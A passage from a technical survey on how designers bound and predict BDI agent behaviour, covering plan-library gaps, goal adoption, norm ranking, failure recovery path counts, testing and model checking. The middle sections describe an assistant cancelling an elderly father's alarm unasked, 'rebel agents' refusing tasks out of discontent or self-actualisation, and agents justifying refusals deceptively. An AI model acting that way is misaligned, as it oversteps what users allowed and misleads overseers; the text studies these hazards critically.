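In 13 of the 32 situations, the agent would start on a plan and then reach a subgoal it could not achieve, by which time it might already have acted. A designer who looked only at the top goal would think the library was complete, since A is always either true or false and there is a plan for each case.

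The measure counts a situation as covered if any plan applies, even a bad one, so a designer could raise the coverage of any goal to 1 by adding a useless plan that always applies. If all situations are treated as equally likely, the measure also gives a gap that the agent will meet every day the same weight as one it will never meet.

Waters and colleagues suggest that many gaps arise because a plan often sets up the conditions for its own later steps, and programmers then tend not to write a plan for the case where those conditions are missing. For example, a robot's plan may unlock a door and later post the subgoal of going through it, and the only plan for that subgoal may require the door to be unlocked. If somebody locks the door again in the meantime, or the robot does so itself while working on another task, the robot has no plan it can use to go through the door.

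Waters and colleagues tested how much such gaps matter by generating artificial agents. Each agent had ten tasks, and each task was a tree with goals nested five deep and gaps in two places. The simulation varied the coverage of the trees and how often facts about the environment changed at random. They then ran different rules for choosing which task to advance and recorded the average share of tasks completed across all conditions.

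| Rule for choosing the next task | Without a check | With a check for an applicable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Finish tasks in order of arrival | 82.5% | 95.1% |
| Round robin | 72.8% | 90.9% |
| Lowest coverage first | – | 96.3% |

Before advancing a task, the agent checks whether the task's next subgoal has an applicable plan. If not, it works on another task and comes back later. Always advancing the task with the lowest coverage while its plans still applied added little to this check on average. It helped more when coverage was low and the environment changed constantly, completing up to 14 percentage points more tasks than taking them in order with the check. Plain round robin did worst because the agent worked on every other task between completing one step and taking the next step that depended on it, which left more time for something to go wrong.

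The size of these gains depends on the kind of gap. Every gap in the experiment arose when something undid a condition that an earlier step had set up. Random changes could restore the condition, so waiting often helped. In the most changeable environment, an agent with 80 similar tasks completed 99% of them when it took them in order and used the check, 57 percentage points more than without the check. But waiting does not help an agent in a lasting situation that its designer never anticipated, which is the kind that concerns Meneguzzi and colleagues. Waters and colleagues also chose the coverage levels themselves, so their results show what happens at a given level, not how much a working library typically covers.

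Waiting has drawbacks even when it works. Waters and colleagues note that an agent shutting down a malfunctioning nuclear reactor should not wait for conditions to improve when it could fail the current plan and try another. The check also makes it harder to predict when a particular task will be finished, because this now depends on when the environment becomes favourable again. The agent completes more of its tasks, but an observer is less able to predict which one it will work on next.

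### Separating goals from actions

The missing plans in the five-belief example are hard to notice because they are below the top level. Caval, El Fallah Seghrouchni and Taillibert (2014), in *Keeping a Clear Separation between Goals and Plans*, see this nesting as a general problem for understanding BDI agents. A plan can both act on the world and adopt new goals, whose plans may do the same. Someone reading a plan cannot tell how many more levels follow, if any. In their example of a Mars rover that analyses soil, the plan for delegating the job to another agent is one level down, and the plan for transmitting results to the lander is five levels down. Plans can also lead back to themselves, producing something like an infinite loop.

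Their solution is a rule that no plan may both act on the environment and adopt goals. Action plans contain only actions, including sending messages. Goal plans adopt goals, put them in order, wait, and test beliefs or incoming messages. A programmer can usually convert a mixed plan by turning its actions into goals. For example, a plan might switch on a sensor, adopt the goal of collecting data and then save the data. It becomes a goal plan with three goals in sequence, and separate action plans switch on the sensor and save the data.

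An agent converted in this way can still do everything it did before, so the rule does not tighten the bound on its behaviour. The rule does make the agent easier to anticipate, because a reader can follow the main course of its behaviour from the goal plans alone. Caval and colleagues compare the rule to the removal of direct access to registers and pointers from programming languages, which made some errors harder to make.

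They tried the approach at the defence company Thales, on a program that simulates a patrol aircraft locating boats from the direction of their radar signals. The program typically ran 20 to 30 agents and supporting components at a time. In the original version, one plan managed the aircraft's entire trajectory and hid both the loop that repeated each movement and the time between movements. In the new version, the goal of moving covers a single step, and the loop and the timing appear in the goal plan. The developers found the new version easier to debug, and they had little difficulty converting the aircraft into an unmanned one with more freedom over its route.

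This is the developers' judgement of their own program, and they give no counts of errors or hours saved. They also found that redesigning an agent from scratch gave better results than converting it piece by piece, so some of the improvement may have come from writing the program a second time.

The trial also showed why nesting is hard to avoid. The developers first put all the aircraft's goals into one goal plan, with sub-plans that it called directly. This gave a complete picture of the agent's behaviour, but Caval and colleagues warn that for an agent running for hours, such a plan can become hard to follow and too rigid to handle unforeseen events. The developers therefore split it into several smaller plans connected by goals. The final design nests goals again, but only in the goal plans, so a reader who reaches an action plan knows that it leads to no further goals.

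## Limiting which goals the agent may adopt

Every subgoal of a BDI agent traces back through its plans to a top-level goal that no plan posted. These top-level goals determine what the agent works towards, so designers can bound its behaviour by limiting them as well as its plans.

### Where goals come from

A hospital delivery robot can get its goals from several sources. Some are in its program from the start, such as being at the dispensary when the morning shift begins. Others arrive as requests, perhaps from a nurse who needs clean linen or from another robot that cannot finish its round. The robot's own plans post subgoals, such as calling the lift. Events can also trigger goals. If the robot detects a spill, for example, it may adopt the goal of getting a cleaner to come.

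The interpreter treats all of these in much the same way, as events that call for an applicable plan. Its cycle has no step for deciding whether the agent should adopt the goal. De Silva and colleagues note that most BDI languages do not support deliberation about this. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, trace the neglect to the underlying models, which usually include either desires or goals but not both, and so contain little about how desires become goals.

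Programmers can partly make up for this with context conditions. The linen plan might require the robot to believe that the person asking works on the ward. But if a visitor asks, the interpreter finds no applicable plan, and the request fails just as it would if the robot had no plan for fetching linen. Unless the programmer adds something more, the program does not distinguish refusing a goal from being unable to achieve it.

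An agent may pursue an adopted goal, suspend it and resume it later, until the goal succeeds or fails or the agent drops it. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2010), in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, point out that designers specify the goals in advance, and only the state of each goal changes while the agent runs. The designer therefore knows which goals the agent could have, but anticipating its next action also requires knowing which of them are active. *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents* proposes stricter rules for these changes of state than an earlier formal account of the life-cycle. The new rules allow only a subset of the runs that the earlier account allows, so an observer has fewer possibilities to consider.

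### Limits written into the program

The simplest restriction is a closed list, where the agent pursues only the goals in its program. Most useful agents must take requests from people, so designers more often fix the kinds of goal an agent accepts. The hospital robot might accept only goals of the form "take item X to room Y". With 200 items and 50 rooms, this form covers 10,000 goals. The designer has in effect approved all of them, including unsafe ones such as taking a strong sedative to the children's playroom.

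Some languages, including PRS, Can and Jadex, let the designer attach a failure condition to a goal, like the one that makes the packing robot give up on a spoiled product. This condition limits how long the agent keeps a goal but does not stop the agent from adopting it.

A maintenance goal is a goal to keep some condition true. The agent acts on it when the condition becomes false, or when a warning sign chosen by the designer indicates that the condition will soon become false. In an example from de Silva and colleagues, a goal of keeping the battery charged becomes active when the charge drops below 20%. The agent keeps such a goal even while the condition is true, so it may never drop the goal.

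A maintenance goal is permanent, but it does not by itself stop the agent from adopting goals that conflict with it. The battery goal makes the robot recharge, but the robot may still accept a long delivery that would run the battery flat unless the program compares the two goals before adopting the second. De Silva and colleagues report that previous work required developers to anticipate and manage such interactions themselves, which is probably infeasible for agents that run for a long time.

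Some languages do let an agent compare goals. In AgentSpeak(RT), a variant of AgentSpeak for tasks with time limits, each goal can have a priority and a deadline. If the agent cannot meet every deadline, it pursues the set of achievable goals that ranks best by priority. This protects important goals, but a nurse now has to know what everyone else has asked for to predict whether the robot will bring the linen.

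### Ranking obligations against desires

Norms, which are rules about what agents must, may or must not do, can also limit an agent's goals. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (Viana, Lucena and Alencar, 2021) lists the parts of a norm, including whom it applies to, what switches it on and off, and the punishments for violating it. A norm needs punishments only if agents can break it, so the designer has to decide when a norm should override an agent's other reasons for acting.

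*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) resolves conflicts among an agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires (BOID) by ranking the if-then rules that represent them. The agent starts from its observations and uses the rules to build a set of conclusions, E. A rule "if a, then w" is applicable when a is in E and the negation of w is not. If several rules are applicable, the agent applies the one with the highest rank, adds w to E and checks the rules again. Each conclusion in E blocks any later conclusion that contradicts it. When no rule can add anything more, E goes to a planner, which works out how to achieve the goals in it.

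There are 24 ways to rank the four components. Broersen and colleagues keep the six that put beliefs first, since the others allow wishful thinking. An agent that ranked desires above beliefs could conclude that it was going on a long holiday even though it knew it could not get time off work.

To see how the six differ, suppose an agent already intends to go to a conference this weekend, is obliged to visit its mother-in-law and would like to stay at home, but can do only one of these. The last column shows what it would do if it had no conference to go to.

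| Ranking | All three conflict | No conference |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Conference | Visit |
| BIDO | Conference | Stay at home |
| BOID, BODI | Visit | Visit |
| BDIO, BDOI | Stay at home | Stay at home |

Broersen and colleagues wrote a prototype and worked through a similar conflict. The agent intends to go to a conference and knows that a secretary has booked an expensive flight. It is obliged not to spend too much on the trip, but it would like a good hotel. With the same rules, the agent chooses the cheap hotel if obligations rank above desires (BIOD) and the good one if desires rank above obligations (BIDO).

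If every rule has its own rank, anyone who knows the rules and the observations can work out which goals the agent will adopt. But a predictable agent may still violate its norms. A BIOD agent ranks obligations above desires, but if it already intends to go to the cinema when it acquires an obligation to visit its mother, it goes to the cinema unless it reconsiders. Whether it obeys depends on whether the obligation or the intention came first. Ranking obligations above intentions removes this dependence, but then anyone who can impose obligations on the agent can also disrupt its plans.

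A fixed ranking can also give poor results when one choice creates further obligations. Broersen and colleagues borrow an example in which Al owes one task to Bob and another to Chris but cannot do both. If Al decides against Bob's task, he must tell Bob. Skipping the task may matter little in itself, but failing to tell Bob would make Al seem unreliable. Al should therefore work out what each choice would oblige him to do before he chooses. A fuller version of BOID does this by building several complete sets of conclusions and then selecting one. Broersen and colleagues suggest several selection methods, including random choice, and concede that all have drawbacks. The fuller version can consider more consequences, but its choice is harder to predict unless the designer also fixes the selection rule.

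### Agents that generate their own goals

All these methods restrict goals that come from the designer, a user or a rule. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) calls agents "autonomous" only if they can generate goals themselves. These agents have motivations, which are lasting preferences such as curiosity, hunger or greed. Greed may lead an agent to generate the goal of robbing a bank, but it is not itself a goal because it does not describe a state to bring about. By this definition, a BDI agent that works only on its users' requests is not autonomous, however cleverly it carries them out.

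Luck and d'Inverno specify how the agent generates goals. It has a set of motivations M, a set of current goals G and a repository K of goals it knows about. For any set of goals S taken from K, a function gives a number for how much achieving S would satisfy the agent's motivations, given the goals it already has. The agent adopts the set with the highest number:

S* = the subset S of K with the largest effect(M, G, S)

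new G = G ∪ S*

A matching rule removes goals when dropping them would best satisfy the agent's motivations. The agent also judges requests by its own motivations and adopts another's goal only if it benefits, so a user has to persuade it to act on a request.

Although this is a formal specification and not an experiment, it shows that the agent's goals remain limited but become much harder to predict. The agent cannot generate a goal outside the repository, but a repository of 20 goals has more than a million subsets, and the best one may change from hour to hour as motivations such as hunger strengthen and weaken.

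A goal generated in this way can serve the user badly even if the program works as specified. Suppose a designer gives a household assistant the motivation of thrift and includes in its repository the goal of cancelling any service that nobody uses. The assistant finds two services that nobody has used for a year: a film subscription at £12 a month and an emergency alarm for the user's elderly father at £30 a month. If a goal's effect is the money it saves, cancelling the films scores 12, the alarm 30 and both 42, so the assistant cancels both. The father had not pressed the button all year because he had not fallen, and the family was paying for the alarm in case he did. The user never asked the assistant to cancel anything, so she may not find out until he needs help.

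The designer could add safety as a second motivation, but this would save the alarm only if the function gave losing it a penalty of more than 30. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe accept in *Autonomy* that, by definition, nobody can control this kind of autonomy from outside. Designers can only guide it through the motivations they build in. *Autonomy* warns that such autonomy could be very dangerous in the control of tanks or missiles, and that other forms of control may be better for safety-critical systems in general.

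Related work in goal reasoning studies agents that change their objectives as well as their plans. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, compares this to the United States giving up its stated objective of peace with the Axis powers after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Such a change can be sensible, but an observer who still predicts the agent's actions from its old goal will get them wrong.

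Some proposals would remove even the limit that a repository sets. In *What if*, Rolf and Crook consider future robots that create goals beyond both their initial programming and their past experience, using a value system that rates how good different states are. A designer could inspect the value system but could not list the goals it might produce. Rolf and Crook argue that if such robots reached human-level autonomy, people might have to accept that the robots would fail ethically as humans do.

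### Agents that refuse goals

An agent that always accepts its user's goals can also serve the user badly. In *R-HTN*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) simulate a user who sends five drones to different destinations. Each move uses one unit of a drone's energy, or more in hazardous areas, which might represent bad weather. These areas disappear and reappear elsewhere without warning, and the user is supposed to steer the drones around them.

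Suppose a drone has 13 units of energy and its shortest route takes ten moves at one unit each. A storm appears across the route, and two of the moves now use three units each. Flying straight on would take 14 units, so the drone would run out before it arrived. Going around would add two moves but take only 12 units. If the drone's only goal is the one the user gave it, and the user is busy with the other four drones, it flies into the storm.

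Muñoz-Avila and colleagues gave their agents directives, which are tests for states that the agent must avoid, such as being in a hazardous area. Before each action, the agent tests its current state and the state it expects the action to produce. When it finds a violation, one version of the agent stops and waits for a new command. The other replaces the action with a permitted one that leaves the agent as close as possible to its destination. The agents are hierarchical task network planners, not BDI agents, but a BDI designer could put similar tests in the interpreter.

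The agents never violated a directive, and they still tried to achieve the user's goals where feasible, though not necessarily in the way the user expected. Obeying directives was easier in the simulation than it would be in practice, because a hazardous area never appeared on top of a drone or boxed one in. The designer also had to foresee the hazard to write the directive, so this method fixes an omission from the agent's goals only after somebody has noticed it. But it reduces predictability only slightly. Users may not know which route a drone will take, or whether it will finish the task, but they know which states it is trying to avoid.

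*The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017) describes a broader class of "rebel agents", which can object to or reject the goals that others assign them. It presents a framework for designing such agents but does not test one. The grounds for refusal include safety, ethics and self-actualisation. For the last of these reasons, an agent might turn down a task that made poor use of its strengths or taught it nothing.

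A rebel agent's predictability depends largely on what triggers its refusals. Aha and Coman cite Briggs and Scheutz's process, in which a robot may refuse a task because it has no obligation to do it, because the priority or timing is wrong, or because the task is impermissible. A user could learn these reasons. But Aha and Coman also suggest that an agent might rebel when a measure of its discontent passes a threshold, or when it projects an unwelcome future. These refusals would be much harder to foresee, since users would have to know the agent's internal state or repeat its projection.

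Part of this difficulty is unavoidable. Aha and Coman observe that rebellion usually arises because the agent and the other party have different information. A refusal is most valuable when the agent knows something the user does not, which is also when the user is least able to predict it. A good explanation would help the user anticipate the next refusal. However, *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) notes that an agent able to justify its rebellion might do so sincerely or deceptively, and a deceptive explanation would leave the user worse at predicting the agent than no explanation.

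### Asking a person first

A designer can also let the agent propose goals but require a person's approval before it adopts them. The household assistant would then have asked about both cancellations, and the user could have agreed to lose the films but kept the alarm. Designers could apply the same check to goals suggested by a language model. The agent can still notice things nobody asked about, and the user knows which goals it has.

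This check is easy to add to the standard interpreter. A new top-level goal starts a new intention, whereas a subgoal joins an existing one, so the program can request approval only when it is about to start an intention. The hospital robot would then ask before taking on a delivery but not before calling the lift. This saves the user many questions, but approving a goal also approves whatever subgoals the robot's plans contain.

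Even so, a busy agent may ask for approval too often. Luck and colleagues discuss this general problem as adjustable autonomy. They describe Barber and Martin's scale, which runs from agents that decide alone, through agents that share decisions, to agents that only follow commands. An agent that needs approval for its goals shares those decisions. The main difficulty is knowing when to move an agent along the scale, and whether a supervisor or the agent should decide this. If the agent decides which goals need approval, a goal it wrongly considers routine will never reach the user.

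Approval also depends on the user paying attention. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues cite experiments by Gartenberg and others in which people controlling several drones frequently failed to reroute them around newly restricted airspace, partly because they were busy with other tasks, such as positioning drones to take photographs. These people were not approving goals, but someone who overlooks a drone heading into danger might also approve a bad goal without reading it properly. The drone that stops and waits for a new command also depends on the attention of the user who was too busy to steer it around the storm.

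## How failure recovery multiplies possible behaviours

An agent may be able to pursue a goal in more ways than anyone can check, even when a user has approved the goal and a designer has written every plan for it. In one example from Winikoff and Cranefield, a library of 42 plans gives an agent about 25 trillion ways to pursue a single goal, counting both successes and failures. If the agent gave up whenever a plan failed, instead of trying another, the same library would give it 742 ways.

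### What an agent does when a plan fails

Failure recovery is what an agent does when a plan fails. Yao, Logan and Thangarajah, in *Robust Execution of BDI Agent Programs by Exploiting Synergies Between Intentions*, describe three ways a plan can fail. The agent may have no applicable plan for a subgoal. It may be unable to carry out an action, as when a robot is too far from an object to pick it up. Or it may carry out the action without getting the intended effect, perhaps because its gripper is faulty.

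Many platforms, including JACK and Jadex, respond to a plan's failure by trying another applicable plan for the same goal. The goal fails only when no untried plan is applicable. The plan that posted the goal then fails too, and the agent looks for an alternative to that plan. Some interpreters choose from the plans that were applicable at the start, while others test the context conditions again because the situation may have changed. For example, when the agent going home finds the buses on strike, retesting lets it consider cycling if the rain has stopped.

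Other languages give the programmer more control. Jason posts an event when a plan fails, and the programmer can write a plan to handle that event. In 3APL and 2APL, programmers can write repair rules that turn a failed plan into a different one. Winikoff and Cranefield could not count the behaviours these methods allow in general, because the programmer's rules can do almost anything. They also considered an agent that posts the goal again without recording which plans have failed. Such an agent has infinitely many possible behaviours, since it can keep failing with the same plan, whereas the standard method keeps the number finite.

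### Counting paths through a goal-plan tree

Winikoff and Cranefield counted paths through goal-plan trees, which *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) calls a standard abstraction of many BDI platforms. A goal succeeds when any one of its plans does, which requires every step of that plan to succeed. A path records one complete attempt at the top goal, listing the actions the agent tried in order and marking the ones that failed.

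The exact formulas assume a uniform tree, in which every goal has j applicable plans. Every plan above the bottom level has k subgoals, which the agent pursues one after another, with ℓ actions before, between and after them. Bottom-level plans have ℓ actions and no subgoals. S is the number of successful paths through a part of the tree, and F is the number of failed ones. A bottom-level plan has S = 1, because all its actions must succeed, and F = ℓ, because any one of them may be the first to fail.

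Without recovery, the agent picks one of a goal's j plans, and the goal succeeds or fails with it. If p is any of the goal's plans, then

S(goal) = j × S(p)

F(goal) = j × F(p)

A plan succeeds if all k of its subgoals do, and the agent may achieve each of them in S(g) ways, where g is any of the subgoals:

S(plan) = S(g)^k

The plan can fail at any step, after completing every step before it. With two subgoals and one action in each slot, its steps are action, subgoal, action, subgoal, action. Adding up the ways to fail at each step in turn gives

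F(plan) = 1 + F(g) + S(g) + S(g) × F(g) + S(g)²

The third term, for example, counts the ways to achieve the first subgoal and then fail at the middle action. For any k and ℓ, the sum becomes

F(plan) = ℓ + (F(g) + ℓ × S(g)) × (1 + S(g) + … + S(g)^(k−1))

Recovery changes only the two formulas for goals. A goal now fails only if all j plans fail, and the agent may try them in any of j! orders:

F(goal) = j! × F(p)^j

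The goal succeeds if the first plan works, or if the first fails and the second works, and so on:

S(goal) = j × S(p) + j(j−1) × F(p) × S(p) + … + j! × F(p)^(j−1) × S(p)

With failure recovery, an agent whose plan fails can try another, so the number of possible behaviours that include both attempts is the number of ways the first plan can fail multiplied by the number of ways the second can succeed or fail.

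### From 8 successful paths to 1,024

A tree with two layers of goals, two plans per goal, two subgoals per plan and one action in each slot has 5 goals, 10 plans and 14 actions.

Each lower goal has two plans, each with a single action (a or b). Without recovery, the goal has two successful paths (a works or b works) and two failed ones. With recovery, it has four successful paths, because each action can also succeed after the other has failed. It still has two failed paths, in which both actions fail in either order.

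An upper plan contains two of these goals. Recovery raises the number of ways the plan can succeed from 2² = 4 to 4² = 16, and the number of ways it can fail from 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 13 to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31.

The top goal chooses between two such plans. Without recovery, the agent has 8 ways to succeed and 26 ways to fail, double the numbers for a single plan. With recovery, it has 1,024 ways to succeed: 2 × 16 = 32 with the first plan it tries, and 2 × 31 × 16 = 992 with the second plan after the first fails. It has 2 × 31² = 1,922 ways to fail.

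| Part of the tree | Successful, no recovery | Failed, no recovery | Successful, with recovery | Failed, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower goal | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Upper plan | 4 | 13 | 16 | 31 |
| Top goal | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |

A third layer of goals brings the tree to 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions. Recovery raises the number of successful paths through this tree from 128 to about 6.33 trillion, and the number of failed paths from 614 to about 18.2 trillion. The library contains the same 62 actions in both cases, but recovery lets the agent combine partly finished plans in far more ways.

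Adding a plan also has a larger effect than a designer might expect. Winikoff and Cranefield derive a formula for going from j plans to j + 1:

S(goal with j + 1 plans) = (j + 1) × (S(p) + F(p) × S(goal with j plans))

In the two-layer tree, adding a third plan for the top goal, with the same structure as the other two, raises the number of successful paths from 1,024 to 3 × (16 + 31 × 1,024) = 95,280, a 93-fold increase.

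### Why more paths can mean fewer failures

Recovery is meant to make agents more reliable, and Winikoff and Cranefield calculate that it does. They consider a tree with three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and three layers, in which every action has a 5% chance of failing. Without recovery, a run succeeds only if 25 actions in a row work, which has a probability of 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. Recovery reduces the agent's rate of failure at the top goal from 72% to 0.81%.

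Yet recovery raises the number of failed paths in this tree from about 6 million to 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷, and failed paths outnumber successful ones by about five to two. The two results are compatible because every path counts equally, however unlikely it is. For example, a goal with two one-action plans has six possible paths with recovery. Two of these are failures, but each requires both actions to fail. If each action has a 5% chance of failing, that happens in only 0.05², or 0.25%, of runs.

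In the two-layer tree, a few behaviours are much more likely than the rest. Only eight paths contain no failed action, and each has five actions. If every action has a 5% chance of failing, the agent follows one of these eight in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of runs, and the other 2,938 paths share the remaining 23%. Recovery lowers the failure rate from 23% to about 2%. An observer will therefore usually see one of the eight failure-free paths, and will see most of the others rarely or never.

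These rare runs are hard to test. In the three-layer tree with the 0.81% failure rate, a tester who ran the agent at random would see a failure about once every 120 runs, and each failure would show only one of an astronomical number of ways to fail.

The 0.81% failure rate also depends on two favourable assumptions. The first is that the agent always has another applicable plan until it has tried all three. If there is a 5% chance that no plan is applicable each time the agent needs one, the failure rate rises to 12.8%, compared with 86% without recovery. The second is that actions fail independently, but a flat battery could make every plan that involves moving fail.

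An agent's own intentions can also interfere with each other. Yao and colleagues simulated agents with ten top-level goals, whose plans could undo conditions that other plans needed. The agents worked on their goals in round-robin order and used standard recovery. Even when every action was reliable and the goals interfered relatively little, the agents achieved an average of 9.3 goals and had to switch plans about 14 times. In the hardest setting, interference was much greater and 30% of actions were unreliable, failing half the time. The agents then achieved an average of 6.6 goals and switched plans about 45 times.

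Yao and colleagues' simulation-based scheduler tries to unblock a plan with steps from other intentions before giving it up. It achieved all ten goals even in the hardest setting, with fewer than two switches on average. The scheduler had an accurate model of what each action might do, and only the agent's actions changed the environment, so it may do less well elsewhere. But the results suggest that retrying was often an inefficient way to repair damage the agent had done itself.

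### How well the counts fit real agents

Winikoff and Cranefield accept that uniform trees are unrealistic. They first checked that their model matched how a real platform runs plans by writing two small trees in JACK and forcing the program through every combination of choices and failures. This produced exactly the 6 and 162 paths they had predicted. The result supports the counting method, but it does not show whether real agents have trees as deep and with as many branches as the ones in the examples.

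Winikoff and Cranefield calculated the number of paths through a system at the carmaker Daimler. *BDI-Agents for Agile Goal-Oriented Business Processes* (Burmeister, Arnold and colleagues, 2008) describes the system, a prototype that guided proposed design changes through evaluation and approval. Its process model had 60 goals to achieve, 85 plans and about 100 context variables. Winikoff and Cranefield found 57 goals in the published diagram and based their calculation on the diagram's shape.

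| Actions assumed per plan | Successful, no recovery | Successful, with recovery | Failed, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 294,912 | 9.66 × 10¹¹ | 6.27 × 10¹¹ |
| 2 | 294,912 | 6.28 × 10¹⁵ | 8.96 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 294,912 | 2.98 × 10²⁰ | 9.69 × 10²⁰ |

With one action per plan, the Daimler tree has fewer paths than the uniform tree with 21 goals, although it has nearly three times as many goals. Estimates based on uniform trees are therefore too high. The difference arises mainly because the Daimler tree offers alternative plans only at the bottom, so the agent cannot abandon a large, partly completed plan and start on another. Even so, the Daimler tree's trillion paths are too many to test.

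Winikoff and Cranefield regard these figures as lower bounds, because they left out branches in the real plans. But the figures may be too high in another respect, because the calculation assumes that when one plan fails, the agent can try any of the others for that goal. Burmeister and colleagues wrote some of the alternatives for different situations. For example, the agent has three plans for determining who is responsible for a change, and it chooses between them based on facts such as whether the person who proposed the change has already taken on the role. If those facts are still the same when one plan fails, the agent may have no other plan to try.

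Burmeister and colleagues tested their prototype with only ten scenarios, yet they report that one of the big challenges was finding context conditions that gave the right result in all of them. Many conditions could depend on the same variable, so changing its value in one task could affect a large part of the process. This difficulty comes from dependencies between plans, which a count of paths does not measure directly.

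Excluding paths with implausibly many failures can make a small tree testable, but not a large one. In the two-layer tree, only 80 of the 2,946 paths have at most one failed action, and 426 have at most two. A tester could run all 426. For the tree with three plans, three subgoals and three layers, Winikoff and Cranefield kept only the paths on which at most 10% of the attempted actions failed. This reduced the total from more than 10¹⁰⁷ to about 10⁴⁸, which is still far too many to test.

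Plans that call themselves can produce such numbers from a much smaller library. Winikoff and Cranefield consider a goal with only two plans. One performs an action and then posts the same goal, and the other performs a single action. This library has about 38 trillion successful paths of up to 62 actions.

All these figures are for an agent pursuing one goal, with its subgoals in a fixed order. An agent that alternates between several intentions has even more paths.

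### Comparison with ordinary programs

Any program with many choices has many paths, so Winikoff and Cranefield also calculated how many paths a conventional program of the same size could have. They excluded loops and measured size by counting statements in the program and actions in the BDI tree. A program with 62 statements has the most paths when it consists of twenty three-way choices and one two-way choice, which gives 2 × 3²⁰, or about 7 billion. The BDI tree with 62 actions has about 900 times as many, counting only successful paths.

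Few programs come near this maximum. A program with seven statements can have up to 12 paths, but the average over all such programs is 4.4. Using the maximum therefore overstates the number of paths in a typical conventional program. However, the comparison originally left out exception handling, the usual way for conventional programs to recover from errors. In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) added exception handling and found that BDI programs still have more paths, even when the conventional program nests its exception handlers unrealistically.

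This comparison matches programs by length rather than by what they do. A conventional program that retried every failed task in every possible order would also have many paths, and would probably be longer. BDI languages provide this behaviour without the programmer writing any code for it, so it is easy to overlook how much of it there is.

### How many tests are enough

The enormous figures matter for testing only if testers need to cover every path. Branch coverage, a weaker and more common standard, requires tests to take every branch at least once, but not every combination of branches. Winikoff (2017) found that it needs far fewer tests. The last column of the table gives the most tests that a conventional program of the same size could need if 1% of its statements were exception handlers, a proportion based on studies of real programs.

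| Actions in the tree | Paths, with recovery | Tests for branch coverage | Tests for a conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 141 | 122 |
| 363 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 627 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 10,777 | 4,362 |
| 776 | 9.1 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 | 6,940 |

*How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016), an earlier version of the analysis, gave 78 tests for the smallest tree instead of 141. A team could run either number of tests. Measured by branch coverage, BDI agents are also only somewhat harder to test than conventional programs, and in the last row they are easier. Turning off failure recovery hardly reduces the number of tests needed, so a designer satisfied with branch coverage has little reason to do so.

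Whether branch coverage is enough depends on how much the agent's earlier actions affect its later ones. Suppose an agent has to get to a meeting and then go home, and can cycle or take the bus each way. If nothing fails, two tests can cover every branch, one where the agent cycles both ways and one where it takes the bus both ways. Neither test would catch a mistake that appears only when the agent takes the bus to the meeting and then decides to cycle home. For example, its context condition for cycling may check that it owns a bicycle, but not that the bicycle is at the meeting.

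Winikoff and Cranefield argue that agents are typically in this position, because their actions change the world they act in later. A plan may work as the agent's first attempt at a goal, but not after a failed plan has moved the agent or used up its supplies. Covering all paths is therefore the more suitable standard for such agents. Winikoff's later papers repeat this argument and call branch coverage a minimum. If designers can show that a subgoal's plans work equally well whatever the agent did before, they can test that subgoal separately and need far fewer combinations. But it is hard to be sure that separate tests cover every situation in which the agent may pursue the subgoal.

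Even testing every path would not check everything, because the same path can run with different data. For example, a plan that moves a robot's arm safely with a light load may cause the arm to drop a heavy one.

Tests can still find faults when they cover only a small fraction of the paths. In *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems*, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues (2022) tested a simulation of how civilians behave in a bushfire against its stated requirements, and found some that it did not meet. But if an agent has a large tree, a team cannot infer from a set of passed tests that no harmful path remains. Winikoff and Cranefield considered keeping trees shallow or turning recovery off, but either would sacrifice the flexibility and robustness that make BDI agents useful. They saw more promise in formal proof, though at the time it could handle only quite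 small systems. Where mistakes would be serious, they recommend safeguards outside the agent, such as a second check on its information or a backup that can take over, like the co-pilot on an airliner.

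## Proving what an agent with fixed plans will choose

A proof can cover behaviours that testing misses. For BDI agents, the usual method is model checking, in which a program works through every state the agent can reach and tests whether a stated property holds. A fixed plan library helps because it lets the program work out everything the agent might do next. Anyone who changes the plans has to run the check again.

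### How model checking works

A state is a snapshot of everything that can affect what happens next. For a BDI agent, it includes the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, the steps it still has to execute, and whatever the model records about its surroundings. The checker starts from the initial state and runs the program. When several things could happen next, such as a sensor reporting rain or no rain, the checker follows one possibility, then returns to follow the others. It can stop following a path when it reaches a state it has already visited, because it has already explored everything that could follow.

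This shortcut makes it possible to check agents with too many paths to test. An agent can do ten jobs in more than 3.6 million different orders, but if only the set of finished jobs matters, there are just 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. The saving is smaller if the agent also remembers other things, such as which plans have failed, because fewer paths then lead to the same state.

Designers write the properties in temporal logic, where □p means p is true now and always will be, and ◇p means p is true now or will be at some point. The property □¬crash fails if the checker finds one state with a crash, and the checker can then show how the agent got there. "Every request eventually gets an answer" fails if the agent can stop or loop forever without answering. If the checker explores all the states and finds no violation, the property holds for every run of the model.

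### Properties about beliefs and intentions

A BDI program stores its beliefs, goals and intentions separately, so a checker can look them up in each state. This is harder in an ordinary program, which may base a decision on dozens of variables without recording which ones represent its reasons. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) use a language that extends temporal logic with operators for beliefs, goals and intentions.

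| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's beliefs |
| G f | f is one of the agent's goals |
| I f | f is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| A f | f was the last action to change the environment, and the agent took it |

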